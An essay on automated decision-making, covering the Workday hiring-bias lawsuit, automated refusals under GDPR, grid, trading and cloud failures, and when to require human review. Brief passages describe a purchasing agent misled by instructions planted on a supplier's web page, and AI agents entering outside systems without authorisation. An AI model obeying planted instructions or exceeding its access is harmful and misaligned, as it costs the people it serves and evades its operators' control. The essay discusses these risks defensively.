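In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, an American supplier of hiring software, for discrimination by race, age and disability. He did not sue the employers that used the software. Mobley is a black man over forty with a finance degree, and he suffers from anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that use Workday's software and has been rejected every time. He once applied at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

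*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) rejected Workday's argument that it only sells software and that American discrimination law doesn't apply to it. Judge Rita Lin wrote that the law covers an employer's agents as well as the employer, and that the plaintiff, Mobley, had plausibly alleged that employers handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting candidates. She asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a supplier whose tool secretly screens out graduates of historically black colleges. The lawyer accepted that an employer who didn't know about this could not be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that nobody would be liable in that case unless the supplier was.

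In her view, by contrast, the supplier of a tool that merely applies an employer's own criteria, such as a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by age, would not be liable. She dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose, but let him argue that its tools had a disparate impact, meaning they disadvantaged a protected group whether or not anyone intended it.

*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes one of Workday's tools, Candidate Skills Match, which compares the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that the tool therefore neither recommended nor rejected anyone. Judge Lin replied that the claim covered taking part in the decision, not only automatic rejection, and that an applicant labelled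 "low" might well count as one the tool had declined to recommend. She allowed the plaintiff, Mobley, to notify people about the lawsuit if they were aged 40 or over, had applied through Workday since September 2020, and had been scored, sorted, ranked or screened by its AI but not recommended. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that time.

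More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools* reports that in June 2026 Lin let claims under Californian law go ahead, and also a claim that the software screens out disabled people through signs such as gaps in their employment. In September the applicants asked her to certify much larger classes, covering race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked her to break up the age group. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). If the age group is broken up, its members could still bring individual cases, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), though few people can afford to sue a software company over one rejected application.

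At the end of 2026, no court had decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. The midnight rejection is weaker evidence than it looks. *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), an article in the *Employee Relations Law Journal*, points out that the employer may have set a minimum requirement and had the software apply it, which would make the software more like Lin's spreadsheet.

Workday's best argument is that the disputed features can't have caused the rejections because they made no difference to outcomes. It says the applicants' own statements describe the same rejection or silence at the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and at nearly 500 that hadn't. But most applications fail everywhere, so a list of failures would look much the same whether or not a tool was biased. A better test would compare how often applicants over and under forty got through at both sets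 of employers. Workday says the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged contain no ages. Lin had suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for them. Employers often avoid recording age or race to show that they don't use it, but this also makes it very hard to find out whether their software disadvantages one group.

### One screen for a whole market

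Suppose 100,000 people each apply to the same ten employers, and each employer rejects half of them. If the employers decide independently, each person has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being rejected by all ten, so about 98 people will be. If all ten use the same screening software and it gives the same answer each time, 50,000 people will be rejected everywhere. Each employer still rejects half of its applicants, so none of them would notice anything unusual in its own figures.

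Real employers were never independent in this way, because they want many of the same things. Ten bus companies will all reject someone who can't drive, with or without software. The problem is shared mistakes. If ten recruiters each wrongly reject 10% of suitable people for unrelated reasons, almost every suitable person will be accepted somewhere. If they all use the same screening software with the same error rate, 10% of suitable people are kept out of the whole trade.

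In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision by one employer usually does a person no moral wrong. If a manager rejects every application in a certain typeface, the applicants can still apply to other firms. But when many firms use the same algorithm, or different algorithms trained on the same data, an arbitrary rule can exclude someone from a large part of working life. Exclusion on that scale requires a justification, which an arbitrary rule can't provide. Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness, so that different firms turn away different people.

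Later studies have tried to measure how often different systems fail the same person. In *Picking on the Same Person?* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues found that models trained on the same data reliably concentrated their errors on the same individuals. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups, Bommasani and colleagues studied commercial services that recognise images, speech and text. Some inputs caused every service on the market to fail, and these shared failures rarely became less common when individual services improved. Neither study followed real job applicants.

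*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, because it included a CV-screening task. The researchers found strongly correlated errors across more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong on one set of test questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. An employer who changes supplier to avoid copying its competitors may therefore still reject many of the same people.

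It is unclear how far any of this applies to Workday. Its software handled almost a million applications a day in 2024, according to *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* in The Spokesman-Review, and the plaintiffs call it "a primary gateway" to work. They say its tools apply common screening logic across employers, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Workday answers that each customer decides which features to use and how to set them up. Two employers can use the same form for uploading CVs but judge differently who is worth an interview. The plaintiffs, and anyone else who claims that one company's software has closed a job market to applicants, therefore need to show that employers share the judgement as well as the software.

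Random selection sometimes means interviewing one applicant instead of another who scored slightly higher. This is easier to accept near the cut-off, where the difference between 59 and 61 is very weak evidence of who would do the job better. Random selection from the whole range of applicants would be a poor way to choose surgeons.

### Approve automatically, refuse by hand

Many people would let software approve applications but require a person to make any refusal. A lender following this rule would have software approve the safest applicants immediately and pass everyone else to a loan officer.

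One reason for the rule is that the lender who chose the software loses money when it wrongly approves a loan, while a wrongful refusal harms an applicant who had no say in the matter. Institutions also learn much less from their wrongful refusals. A bad loan shows up in the accounts within a year or two, but the lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. A program trained on the lender's records can therefore repeat this mistake indefinitely. The lender could test for it by lending to a few randomly chosen applicants who narrowly missed the cut-off and seeing how many repay.

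California's Physicians Make Decisions Act has applied the rule to health insurance since January 2025. Insurers may use software in deciding whether a treatment is medically necessary, but only a doctor or another qualified health professional can refuse, delay or reduce the treatment on that ground. Including delay was wise, because an insurer could otherwise keep requesting paperwork until the patient gave up, without formally refusing the treatment.

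The evidence on rubber-stamping suggests that a doctor may sign a refusal without properly judging the claim. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a large American insurer, had used a program to help refuse more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of its system. The Californian law requires a qualified person but sets no minimum time, so an insurer working at this speed could probably meet much of what the law requires. The law also doesn't cover refusals on other grounds, such as a treatment that the policy excludes, or the health plans that many large employers fund themselves under federal law.

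The rule that a person must make each refusal works badly when people compete for a fixed number of places. If 200 people apply for a job and the software picks ten to interview, it has also refused the other 190. Under the rule, the employer would need someone to read those 190 applications. The rule suits loans and medical treatment better, because approving one person doesn't normally prevent the approval of another.

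Approval can do harm too. A borrower who can't repay a loan may lose her home. Someone whose benefit the software approves in error may have to repay it years later, after spending it on food. And if the software approves most people in one minute but sends members of one group to a three-week queue far more often than others, that group is worse off even if the loan officer eventually approves them all.

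I think the rule is still a good default when the refusal is serious, places aren't scarce, and the person issuing the refusal has enough time to look for what the program missed.

### What the law requires

The European Union's main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

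The word "solely" lets lenders and credit agencies avoid the rule. A bank can have an employee sign the refusal, while the agency that calculated the score says that it never refused anyone. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and it withheld the details as a trade secret. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It noted that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

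The court's reasoning resembles Judge Lin's. In both cases one company assessed people and another refused them, so each could blame the other, and both rulings held that the company making the assessment could be covered by the law. The SCHUFA test leaves room for argument, because a lender that gives the score half the weight, or departs from what it suggests in a tenth of cases, can still argue that it doesn't draw on the score strongly.

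In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. The new wording would present automated decisions as allowed on stated conditions, and would clarify that a company can call one "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. A lender could then use the contract exception for almost any online loan. Applicants would have little chance of stopping the automated decision, so their right to have a person intervene would matter more. Britain had already moved in this direction with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits most significant automated decisions with safeguards and keeps the stricter rule for sensitive data, such as health records.

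The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, and people who challenge an automated refusal mostly rely on older laws against discrimination, as Mobley does. California has gone further than most states. Since October 2025, its civil rights rules have required employers to keep the data from automated hiring decisions for four years, which should make cases like Mobley's easier to prove or disprove. In September 2026, it banned firing decisions made by AI alone. As with "solely" in Article 22, how much the ban protects workers depends on what a manager must do before a decision no longer counts as made by AI alone. The ban also doesn't help applicants whom software has rejected.

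The main test in these laws is whether a person took part in the decision. Robodebt would have been unlawful even if a clerk had signed every letter, and a fully automatic refusal may do little harm if the data is accurate and the appeal is quick and fair. A legislature that wanted to prevent wrongful refusals would also have to consider how often the software is wrong, whom its errors affect, and how many people get the decision changed when they complain.

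### When automated screening widens opportunity

Recruiters and loan officers also exclude people for bad reasons, and some programs have let in applicants whom humans would have missed. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, by the economist Bo Cowgill, reports an experiment at a software company in which a program chose some of the candidates for interview. The people it picked were 14% more likely than the recruiters' choices to pass the interviews and get an offer. It also favoured more candidates without a personal referral or a degree from an elite university.

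A program's design can affect both the quality and the diversity of the applicants it selects. *Hiring as Exploration*, by Li, Raymond and Bergman, used a large American company's records to compare two programs for choosing whom to interview. The first picked applicants who resembled people the company had hired before. Its picks were more likely to be hired than the recruiters' were, but far fewer of them were black or Hispanic. The second gave extra credit to applicants whose chances were harder to predict, including those from groups the company had rarely interviewed, and updated its predictions using the results. It also improved on the recruiters' choices, and it selected a more diverse group. The researchers worked from past records, so they had to estimate how applicants the company never interviewed would have done. Being hired also doesn't show that someone would do the job well.

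A program can also gather better evidence and leave the decision to a person. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel studied about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs, mostly in the Philippines, in *Voice AI in Firms* (2025). Applicants were randomly assigned to an interview with a recruiter or an AI, and recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI got 12% more job offers, and more of those who started work were still there a month later.

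Automation has widened access to credit in at least one large programme. During the pandemic, the American government guaranteed emergency loans to small businesses and let private lenders choose which firms to serve. Howell, Kuchler and colleagues found in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (2024) that black-owned firms got these loans mainly from lenders with automated systems, especially in places with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their processing, they lent to more black-owned firms than before. This suggests that some of these firms had been losing out because of who handled their applications. The lenders bore no credit risk, however, so the study can't show how fairly software would judge who is likely to repay.

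## What may software do alone when it runs power grids, markets and networks?

Software that runs a power grid, a market or a computer network may have to act before anyone can review what it does. The equipment that protects a power line, for example, can't wait even a second. Acting without review is acceptable if waiting would do more harm than acting, if people have decided beforehand what the software will do and when it must stop, and if they can take over when it fails. These conditions are hard to meet, because automatic systems that each work well on their own can still fail together.

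### The argument from speed

When a tree touches a high-voltage line, a very large current can run through it to the ground. This can damage the line and the equipment at either end, or start a fire. A protective relay measures the line's current and voltage and, if the readings look like a fault, triggers a circuit breaker that disconnects the line. This usually takes about a tenth of a second. A person needs around a quarter of a second just to press a button when a light comes on, and an operator would first have to work out which line had the fault. If the relay had to wait for an operator's approval, the damage would happen before the line was disconnected.

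An engineer decides in advance when a protective relay will disconnect a power line, by choosing the relay's settings. Suppose a line normally carries up to 1,000 amps and a short circuit near the relay would push the current above 5,000. A relay set to trip at 1,200 amps would catch almost every fault, but it might also disconnect a healthy line on a hot afternoon when air conditioning raises demand. A relay set at 4,500 would leave the busy line connected, but it might miss a fault at the far end, where the current is weaker. Nobody can review each disconnection in time, but the engineer can spend a week choosing the setting, simulate the results and ask a colleague to check them.

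The argument that software must act alone because people are too slow applies to only part of what a grid's software does. An operator who has just lost a line may have half an hour to reroute the power, and a company planning its maintenance has weeks.

### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to an estimated 50 million people in the north-eastern and midwestern United States and in Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) put the cost in the United States at between $4 billion and $10 billion.

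The trouble began at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company. Events moved much faster at the end than at the beginning, according to the task force's timeline.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's computer failures begin |
| 15:05 | The first of three major FirstEnergy lines is about to fail |
| 16:05:57 | Another major line, Sammis-Star, disconnects |
| 16:10:36 to 16:10:38.6 | Lines in Michigan disconnect, and Ohio separates from Pennsylvania |
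| 16:10:45 | The Northeast separates from the rest of the eastern grid |
| 16:12 | What remains of the grid in the Northeast has split into several "islands" |

FirstEnergy's alarm software stopped working without giving any sign. According to The Register (2004), the operators relied on outdated information while three high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees and disconnected. They trusted their screens so much that they discounted phone calls warning that conditions were getting worse. This was automation bias in the form of an error of omission. If the software had sent a signal every minute to show that it was running, a missing signal would have warned the operators.

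The operators had about an hour between losing the first major line and losing Sammis-Star, so the alarm failure had nothing to do with a lack of time. The task force concluded that people could have prevented the blackout. Its main recommendation was to make reliability rules mandatory, with substantial penalties.

After the Sammis-Star transmission line disconnected, people had far less chance of stopping the blackout. The technical report *August 14, 2003, Blackout* concludes that the installed protection and controls could have stopped the cascade only with difficulty, if at all. An official quoted by Fox News (2015) said the final collapse took "roughly 11 seconds" and that a person could do very little in that time.

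The relays spread the blackout by working as their settings required. Layton, in a training course for engineers, explains that many of the key lines had impedance relays, which responded to overloads although the lines had no fault. Such a relay divides the voltage by the current:

Z = V/I

Here Z is the impedance in ohms, V the voltage and I the current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so Z falls sharply. Suppose a line normally runs at 200,000 volts and 1,000 amps, which gives 200 ohms, and an engineer has set the relay to trip below 80. A nearby short circuit might bring the line to 50,000 volts and 5,000 amps, or 10 ohms, and the relay rightly disconnects it. But if other lines have failed and this one is carrying their power as well, it might run at 180,000 volts and 2,400 amps. That gives 75 ohms, so the relay disconnects a line that has no fault. (The figures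 are invented, and real relays also take account of the timing between voltage and current.)

The power from that line then moves to the lines still connected. Their load rises, their voltage drops, and their relays may reach the same threshold. Generators also have protective equipment, which shuts many of them down.

Disconnecting a power line protects it, because a line without current can't overheat. But when dozens of lines disconnect within minutes, the grid as a whole fails. An engineer who considers only how to protect each part can therefore design a system that causes a blackout while protecting every part.

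If the relays had stayed closed, the blackout might have started later but lasted much longer, because overloaded lines can sag into trees or break, and a damaged transformer can take months to replace. It is better to cut off some customers on purpose so that the rest keep their supply. Grids have equipment that does this automatically when the frequency or voltage drops too far, but someone has to decide beforehand which districts will lose power and make sure that none of them contains a hospital.

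### What the blackout says about moral machines

Wallach and Allen cited the blackout as a reason to build moral machines. They claimed that it left "almost no time for human intervention", a line Danielson quotes in his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. This fairly describes the last few minutes, but in the hour before them, operators had time to intervene and didn't know they needed to. Wallach and Allen also emphasized power plants, although the relays on the lines did much to spread the failure.

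These omissions affect the argument because a relay that could reason about morality would still have measured only its own line. It couldn't have known that disconnecting the line would help to leave millions of people without power. The relay needed better settings or information about the rest of the grid, and the operators needed a working alarm, none of which requires a machine with moral judgement.

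The blackout better illustrates their other concern, that programmers can't always predict how a complex system will handle new inputs. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) attribute this partly to different companies and teams building the parts, so that perhaps nobody fully understands the whole. An engineer could have predicted what any one relay would do at a given voltage and current. It was much harder to predict how hundreds of them would affect one another, and nobody had the job of reading all their settings together on the afternoon of 14 August.

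### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, traced the loss to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). Knight accepted the SEC's order without admitting or denying the findings.

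Knight's order router took each customer's order, split it into smaller ones and sent these to the exchanges. The router's old code had a counter that stopped it once the customer had all the shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether the old code still worked. In late July 2012 a technician missed one of the router's eight servers when installing new software, and nobody checked. The new software used a setting that had once switched on the old code, so orders with that setting would start the old code on the missed server.

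At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing staff about an error in the router, and it sent 97 messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, the eighth server processed 212 customer orders. It had no working counter, so it kept sending new orders long after the customers had their shares. It made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed about $3.15 billion of other shares that it had sold without owning.

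Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, so they were on the loop. But the monitoring program didn't show them Knight's limits or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run the old code too.

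Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where these trades collected, but the limit didn't stop any orders. The unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or about $2.5 million a second. At that average pace, an automatic stop at $2 million would have halted the orders within the first second. Knight might have needed a higher limit to keep trading on busy mornings, but a limit of $100 million would still have halted them in under a minute.

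An SEC rule already required brokers to have controls that block orders beyond a preset amount of capital. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under this rule (SEC, 2013). It also had an earlier warning in October 2011, when it left test data in use after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed the system involved but didn't broadly check whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

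Speed is a weaker reason to let software act alone in trading than in relays. No rule can slow the damage from a short circuit, but a share order is urgent mainly because other traders' software is fast, and a regulator could slow everybody down. Stopping is also safer for a broker than for a power line. If Knight had switched off the router at 9:31, its customers could have gone to other brokers, and Knight would have avoided most of the loss.

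### Amazon's missing address

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage to other companies. On 19 October 2025, at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs lost contact with DynamoDB, one of its databases, at its data centres in northern Virginia. The disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m. the next day, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the affected services. AWS apologised but gave no figure for the losses.

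Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its address in the domain name system, the internet's directory. One AWS program, the Planner, regularly draws up new lists of addresses. Another, the Enactor, writes these lists into the directory. AWS runs three copies of the Enactor in separate locations so that if one fails, the others can carry on.

That night one Enactor was running unusually slowly. Before starting, it had checked that its list was newer than the one in use. While it worked, a second Enactor wrote a much newer list, which the slow Enactor then overwrote with its own. The second Enactor then deleted old lists in a routine clean-up, including the one the slow Enactor had just put into use. This left the directory with no address for DynamoDB, and none of the three copies could repair it.

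Engineers found the cause within 50 minutes and restored the address by 2:25 a.m. By then other systems had problems. The program that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them and tried to reconnect to them all, but there were so many that its attempts expired before it could complete them. It then queued more attempts and fell further behind. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers reduced the incoming work and began restarting parts of the program, and it recovered at 5:28 a.m.

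A safety mechanism then made things worse, much as the relays had in 2003. AWS's load balancers spread traffic among many computers, and automatic checks remove any that seem faulty. Some new computers failed these checks only because their network settings hadn't arrived yet. The repeated failures overloaded the checking system, which began removing healthy equipment too. This precaution can do harm when it removes so many computers at once that too few remain to handle the traffic. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m., which brought the healthy equipment back.

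AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also said it would limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when checks fail. That limit will help even if the checks next fail for a different reason.

### Why averages mislead

If a network's software takes 10,000 actions a day and gets 0.1% of them wrong, it makes an average of ten errors a day. That average doesn't show whether the errors come separately or all at once. AWS had three Enactors, and if each failed on one day in 1,000 for unrelated reasons, all three would fail on the same day about once in 2.7 million years. Separate copies give this protection against a broken machine, but not against a mistake in the code they share.

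The table compares two systems with the same average failure rate. In the first, each action has an independent 0.1% chance of going wrong. In the second, a shared fault makes every action go wrong on one day in 1,000, and no actions go wrong on the other days.

| | Separate errors | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors a day | 10 | 10 |
| An ordinary day | Usually between 4 and 16 errors | No errors |
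| The worst day in about 1,000 | About 21 errors | 10,000 errors |
| Chance that a 30-day trial finds no errors | Practically none | 97% |
| Time to repair the worst day's errors, at 50 a day | Less than a day | 200 days |

A one-month trial is especially misleading. A manager who tested both systems would almost certainly see around 300 errors from the first and probably none from the second, and would choose the second. Even after a year, the second system would have a 69% chance of having made no errors.

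Real systems usually fall between these extremes, and a standard formula gives the spread:

Variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

- n is the number of actions a day, here 10,000.
- p is the chance that any one action goes wrong, here 0.001.
- ρ (rho) is the correlation between errors in any two actions on the same day. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together.

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far a day's total typically strays from ten. It is about 3 errors when ρ is 0, about 32 when ρ is 0.01, and about 316 when ρ is 1. A correlation of 0.01 would be very hard to notice by comparing pairs of actions, but it makes the daily total ten times as variable.

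The average error rate still matters. Over 1,000 days both systems make about 10,000 errors, and if each error did the same harm whenever it happened, the two systems would be about equally harmful. Shared faults even have the advantage that people notice them. Newspapers around the world covered the Amazon outage, but ten separate errors a day can continue for years because each victim thinks she is the only one affected.

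Errors in infrastructure usually do more harm when they happen at the same time. A family that loses power alone can charge a phone next door, but when a whole city loses power, the neighbours have none either, petrol pumps stop, and every hospital needs generator fuel at once. People who approve software to run infrastructure should ask what its worst day would look like, and whether they could cope with it, before they ask how it performs on average.

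### People who cannot opt out

Suppose a woman at home depends on a ventilator with an eight-hour battery. In a blackout like that of 2003, she could be without power for days after the battery ran out. She had no say in the settings of the relays between her and the power station. Unlike the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner, who can return it to the shop, she can't switch to a different grid.

The three cases differ in how much choice the people affected had. Knight's shareholders had chosen to invest in a trading company and bore most of the loss. Other traders had not chosen Knight's software, and its orders gave some of them worse prices and others better ones. AWS's customers had signed contracts, and those that kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still reach those copies during the outage. But someone who used an app built on AWS had probably never heard of DynamoDB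 and had no say in whether the app's maker paid for a second copy.

People can't each consent to how a grid is run, so public rules have to partly take the place of consent. A utility also has too little incentive to be careful on its own. It pays the full cost of trimming trees and testing alarms, but when a failure spreads, most of the people who lose power may be other companies' customers. FirstEnergy's problems in Ohio contributed to blackouts in New York and Ontario. The task force's call for compulsory rules therefore makes sense even if most utilities behave responsibly.

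Dependence on these systems can be a reason for automation as well as against it. The woman with the ventilator needs relays that act in a tenth of a second, because without them faults would damage more equipment and she would lose power more often. AWS maintains hundreds of thousands of directory records for DynamoDB alone, more than any staff could keep current by hand. A machine that nobody supervises in the moment is sometimes the best way to provide the reliable supply the woman is owed. She is also owed preparation for when it fails, such as a larger battery or a place on the utility's list of people to check on first.

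### Trading halts

Stock markets can return control to people in an unusually simple way, by halting trading. In the United States, trading in all shares pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close. A fall of 13% brings another 15-minute pause, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 15-minute pauses apply only before 3:25 p.m. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, a 7% fall triggered a pause on four days.

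Officials chose the thresholds in advance, like a relay's settings, so nobody has to decide during a panic whether the fall is bad enough to justify a pause. During the pause, people can check whether the news is real and switch off malfunctioning software.

But badly chosen thresholds can do harm. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5% and closed it for the day at 7%. Once prices neared a threshold, investors had a reason to sell before trading stopped, and the gap between the two thresholds was small. The market closed early on two of the first four days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading, and regulators then suspended the scheme.

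A market-wide halt also catches only some faults. Knight's router was buying some stocks and selling others, so it could lose a lot of money without moving the whole index by 7%. American exchanges now also pause individual stocks whose prices move too far too quickly. But a limit on Knight's own orders would have suited it best, because the firm could have stopped its router without interrupting anyone else's trading.

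A 15-minute halt suits a market because most people can wait that long to sell their shares, but nobody can pause a power grid for 15 minutes while they think.

### Manual fallback and separate safety systems

Other infrastructure relies more on people taking over by hand. No operator is fast enough to replace the relay, but operators can replace slower software. If the program that decides how much each power station should generate breaks down, they can telephone the stations and tell them what to produce. This may cost more and waste some fuel, but it keeps electricity flowing.

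A manual fallback has to work without the system that has failed. During the Amazon outage, engineers had to repair some internal tools before they could continue the recovery. Customers also couldn't open support cases until 2:40 a.m. AWS had moved its support centre to another region, but a program that checked accounts was returning invalid answers and kept legitimate customers out. A utility would have the same problem if its emergency phone numbers were on the network that failed. Operators also need practice, since someone who last ran a plant by hand six years ago won't do it well in an emergency.

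Engineers can also separate the software that makes a process efficient from the equipment that keeps it safe. Suppose a waterworks uses AI to vary the speed of its pumps and save electricity. A separate pressure switch, with its own sensor, stops the pumps if the pressure in the main goes above a fixed limit. The AI has no connection that would let it change the limit or turn off the switch. If the AI miscalculates, it can waste money, but the switch will stop the pumps before the pressure bursts the pipe.

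This separation costs money because the waterworks has to buy and maintain a second sensor that may do nothing for years. If the switch stops the pumps every week, managers may also be tempted to raise its limit or disconnect it to avoid complaints. And the switch has the same weakness as the relays in 2003, because it protects the pipe by stopping the water. That is fine for an hour if the reservoir on the hill is full, but it could be dangerous if firefighters need the water or every pumping station stops at once.

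### Official guidance on AI

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is the main current guidance on AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that control physical processes such as water treatment and power generation. Nine security agencies from seven countries, with the American agency CISA listed first, published it jointly in December 2025.

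It has four principles, which Cyber Compliance Watch summarises. Operators should understand the particular risks of AI in these settings. They should consider whether a given use is justified and how to protect the data involved. They should govern the system through continuous testing, security audits and compliance with regulations. The fourth principle covers safety and security practices, including human oversight, transparency and plans for incidents involving the AI.

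CISA warns that a model can drift, becoming less accurate as the process changes. A model that learned how a pump behaves when new may misjudge it after five years of wear, even though nobody has altered the software. CISA also warns that AI may bypass a safety process. The pressure switch guards against this only if the AI can't reach it, so a company that later connects everything to one network may remove that protection without meaning to. The danger is greater with AI agents, which in 2026 got into outside organisations' systems without authorisation.

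The form of human oversight has to depend on how fast the software acts. An engineer can approve an AI's plan for tomorrow's pumping before it takes effect. For an action that takes a tenth of a second, she can only approve the settings in advance, test them under both ordinary and bad conditions, and check afterwards that they worked as expected.

Robodebt, FirstEnergy's alarm, Knight's router and Amazon's Enactors were all conventional software. An operator who applied these principles only to AI would therefore leave out much of the software that can already cause a blackout.

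## Which decisions can be left to a machine?

People can leave a decision to a machine if its mistakes would be minor or easy to correct in time, if one fault can't affect many people before somebody notices, and if the machine has done at least as well as people on similar cases. The case for using a machine is stronger when the decision is urgent, and weaker when it requires discretion or when the affected person has no way to contest the result. These considerations often conflict. Comparing the likely consequences resolves some of the conflicts, but a few limits should hold regardless of the result.

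### Seven things to ask about a decision

How much other considerations matter depends largely on how severe a mistake could be. A library program that wrongly refuses to renew a book costs the reader a small fine. A pharmacy program that misplaces a decimal point could give a patient ten times the right dose of a blood thinner. Most of the pharmacy program's mistakes may be harmless, such as a misspelt street name, so the worst plausible mistake is a better guide than the typical one to whether a program should decide alone.

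A mistake matters less if people can undo it in time. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) contrast an agent that adds a pending note to a case file with one that submits the finished filing. A caseworker can amend the note before submission, but reversing the filing takes a formal cancellation or an appeal. They treat reversibility as a property of the action, whoever authorised it. An official who signs off the filing may catch a mistake, but signing it off doesn't make the filing easier to withdraw.

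One fault can also affect many cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) describes an imaginary purchasing agent that reads a supplier's web page. The page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable, so the agent places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. A clerk who misread the page would have placed one bad order. A weekly review would have cut the agent's total to about ten.

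Some decisions call for discretion, which means choosing among several answers that the rules allow. Adding up the years someone has paid into a pension has one right answer. Deciding whether a parent had a good enough reason to take a child out of school for a week may not, and two sensible head teachers could disagree. A machine might learn to judge such cases well, but nobody can check its decisions against a list of correct answers.

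Waiting for a person to approve a decision sometimes does more harm than a mistake would. If an old man's fall detector goes off and he doesn't answer his phone, a program should call an ambulance at once, because a wasted journey does far less harm than leaving him on the floor with a broken hip. If a program recommends a cheaper care plan for him, the recommendation can wait a week for a nurse to read it.

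People can contest a machine's mistake only if they know about it and have somewhere to appeal. Someone who is sent an automatic speeding fine gets a photograph, a time and a place, and can show that she had already sold the car. If software selects a traveller for extra searches at every airport, he may never learn that a program chose him, or why.

It also matters whether anyone has shown that the machine does at least as well as the people who do the job now. A fair test gives both the same cases. A post office can test a program that reads addresses by checking its answers against the envelopes, but a prison service can't test a parole program this way, because it never finds out what the prisoners it kept inside would have done if released.

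Adding up the answers to get a score would be unsafe, because a good record and a quick appeal don't make up for a fatal dose. But deployers can often change the answers by changing the action. A bank worried about fraud could have its program freeze an account for two hours instead of closing it, since staff can undo a freeze.

### When review pays for itself

Several of these considerations fit into one calculation. Having a person review a machine's decision is worth the cost if:

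p·r·L > c + (1 − p)·q·M

- p is the chance that the machine's decision is wrong.
- r is the share of wrong decisions that reviewers catch.
- L is the loss from a wrong decision that nobody catches.
- c is the cost of one review.
- q is the share of sound decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn.
- M is the loss from wrongly overturning one.

The left side is the average loss that review prevents per case, and the right side is the total burden of review, including the harm reviewers do.

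Suppose an online marketplace for small traders uses a program to decide refund requests and close accounts that look fraudulent. The program is wrong 2% of the time at each task. Human reviewers cost $3 a case, catch 70% of the errors and overturn 1% of the sound decisions. Wrongly granting or refusing a refund costs $40. A wrongful closure costs the trader $5,000 in lost sales, while reopening a real fraudster's account costs $100.

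| Average per case | $40 refund | Account closure |
|---|---|---|
| Loss that review prevents | $0.56 | $70.00 |
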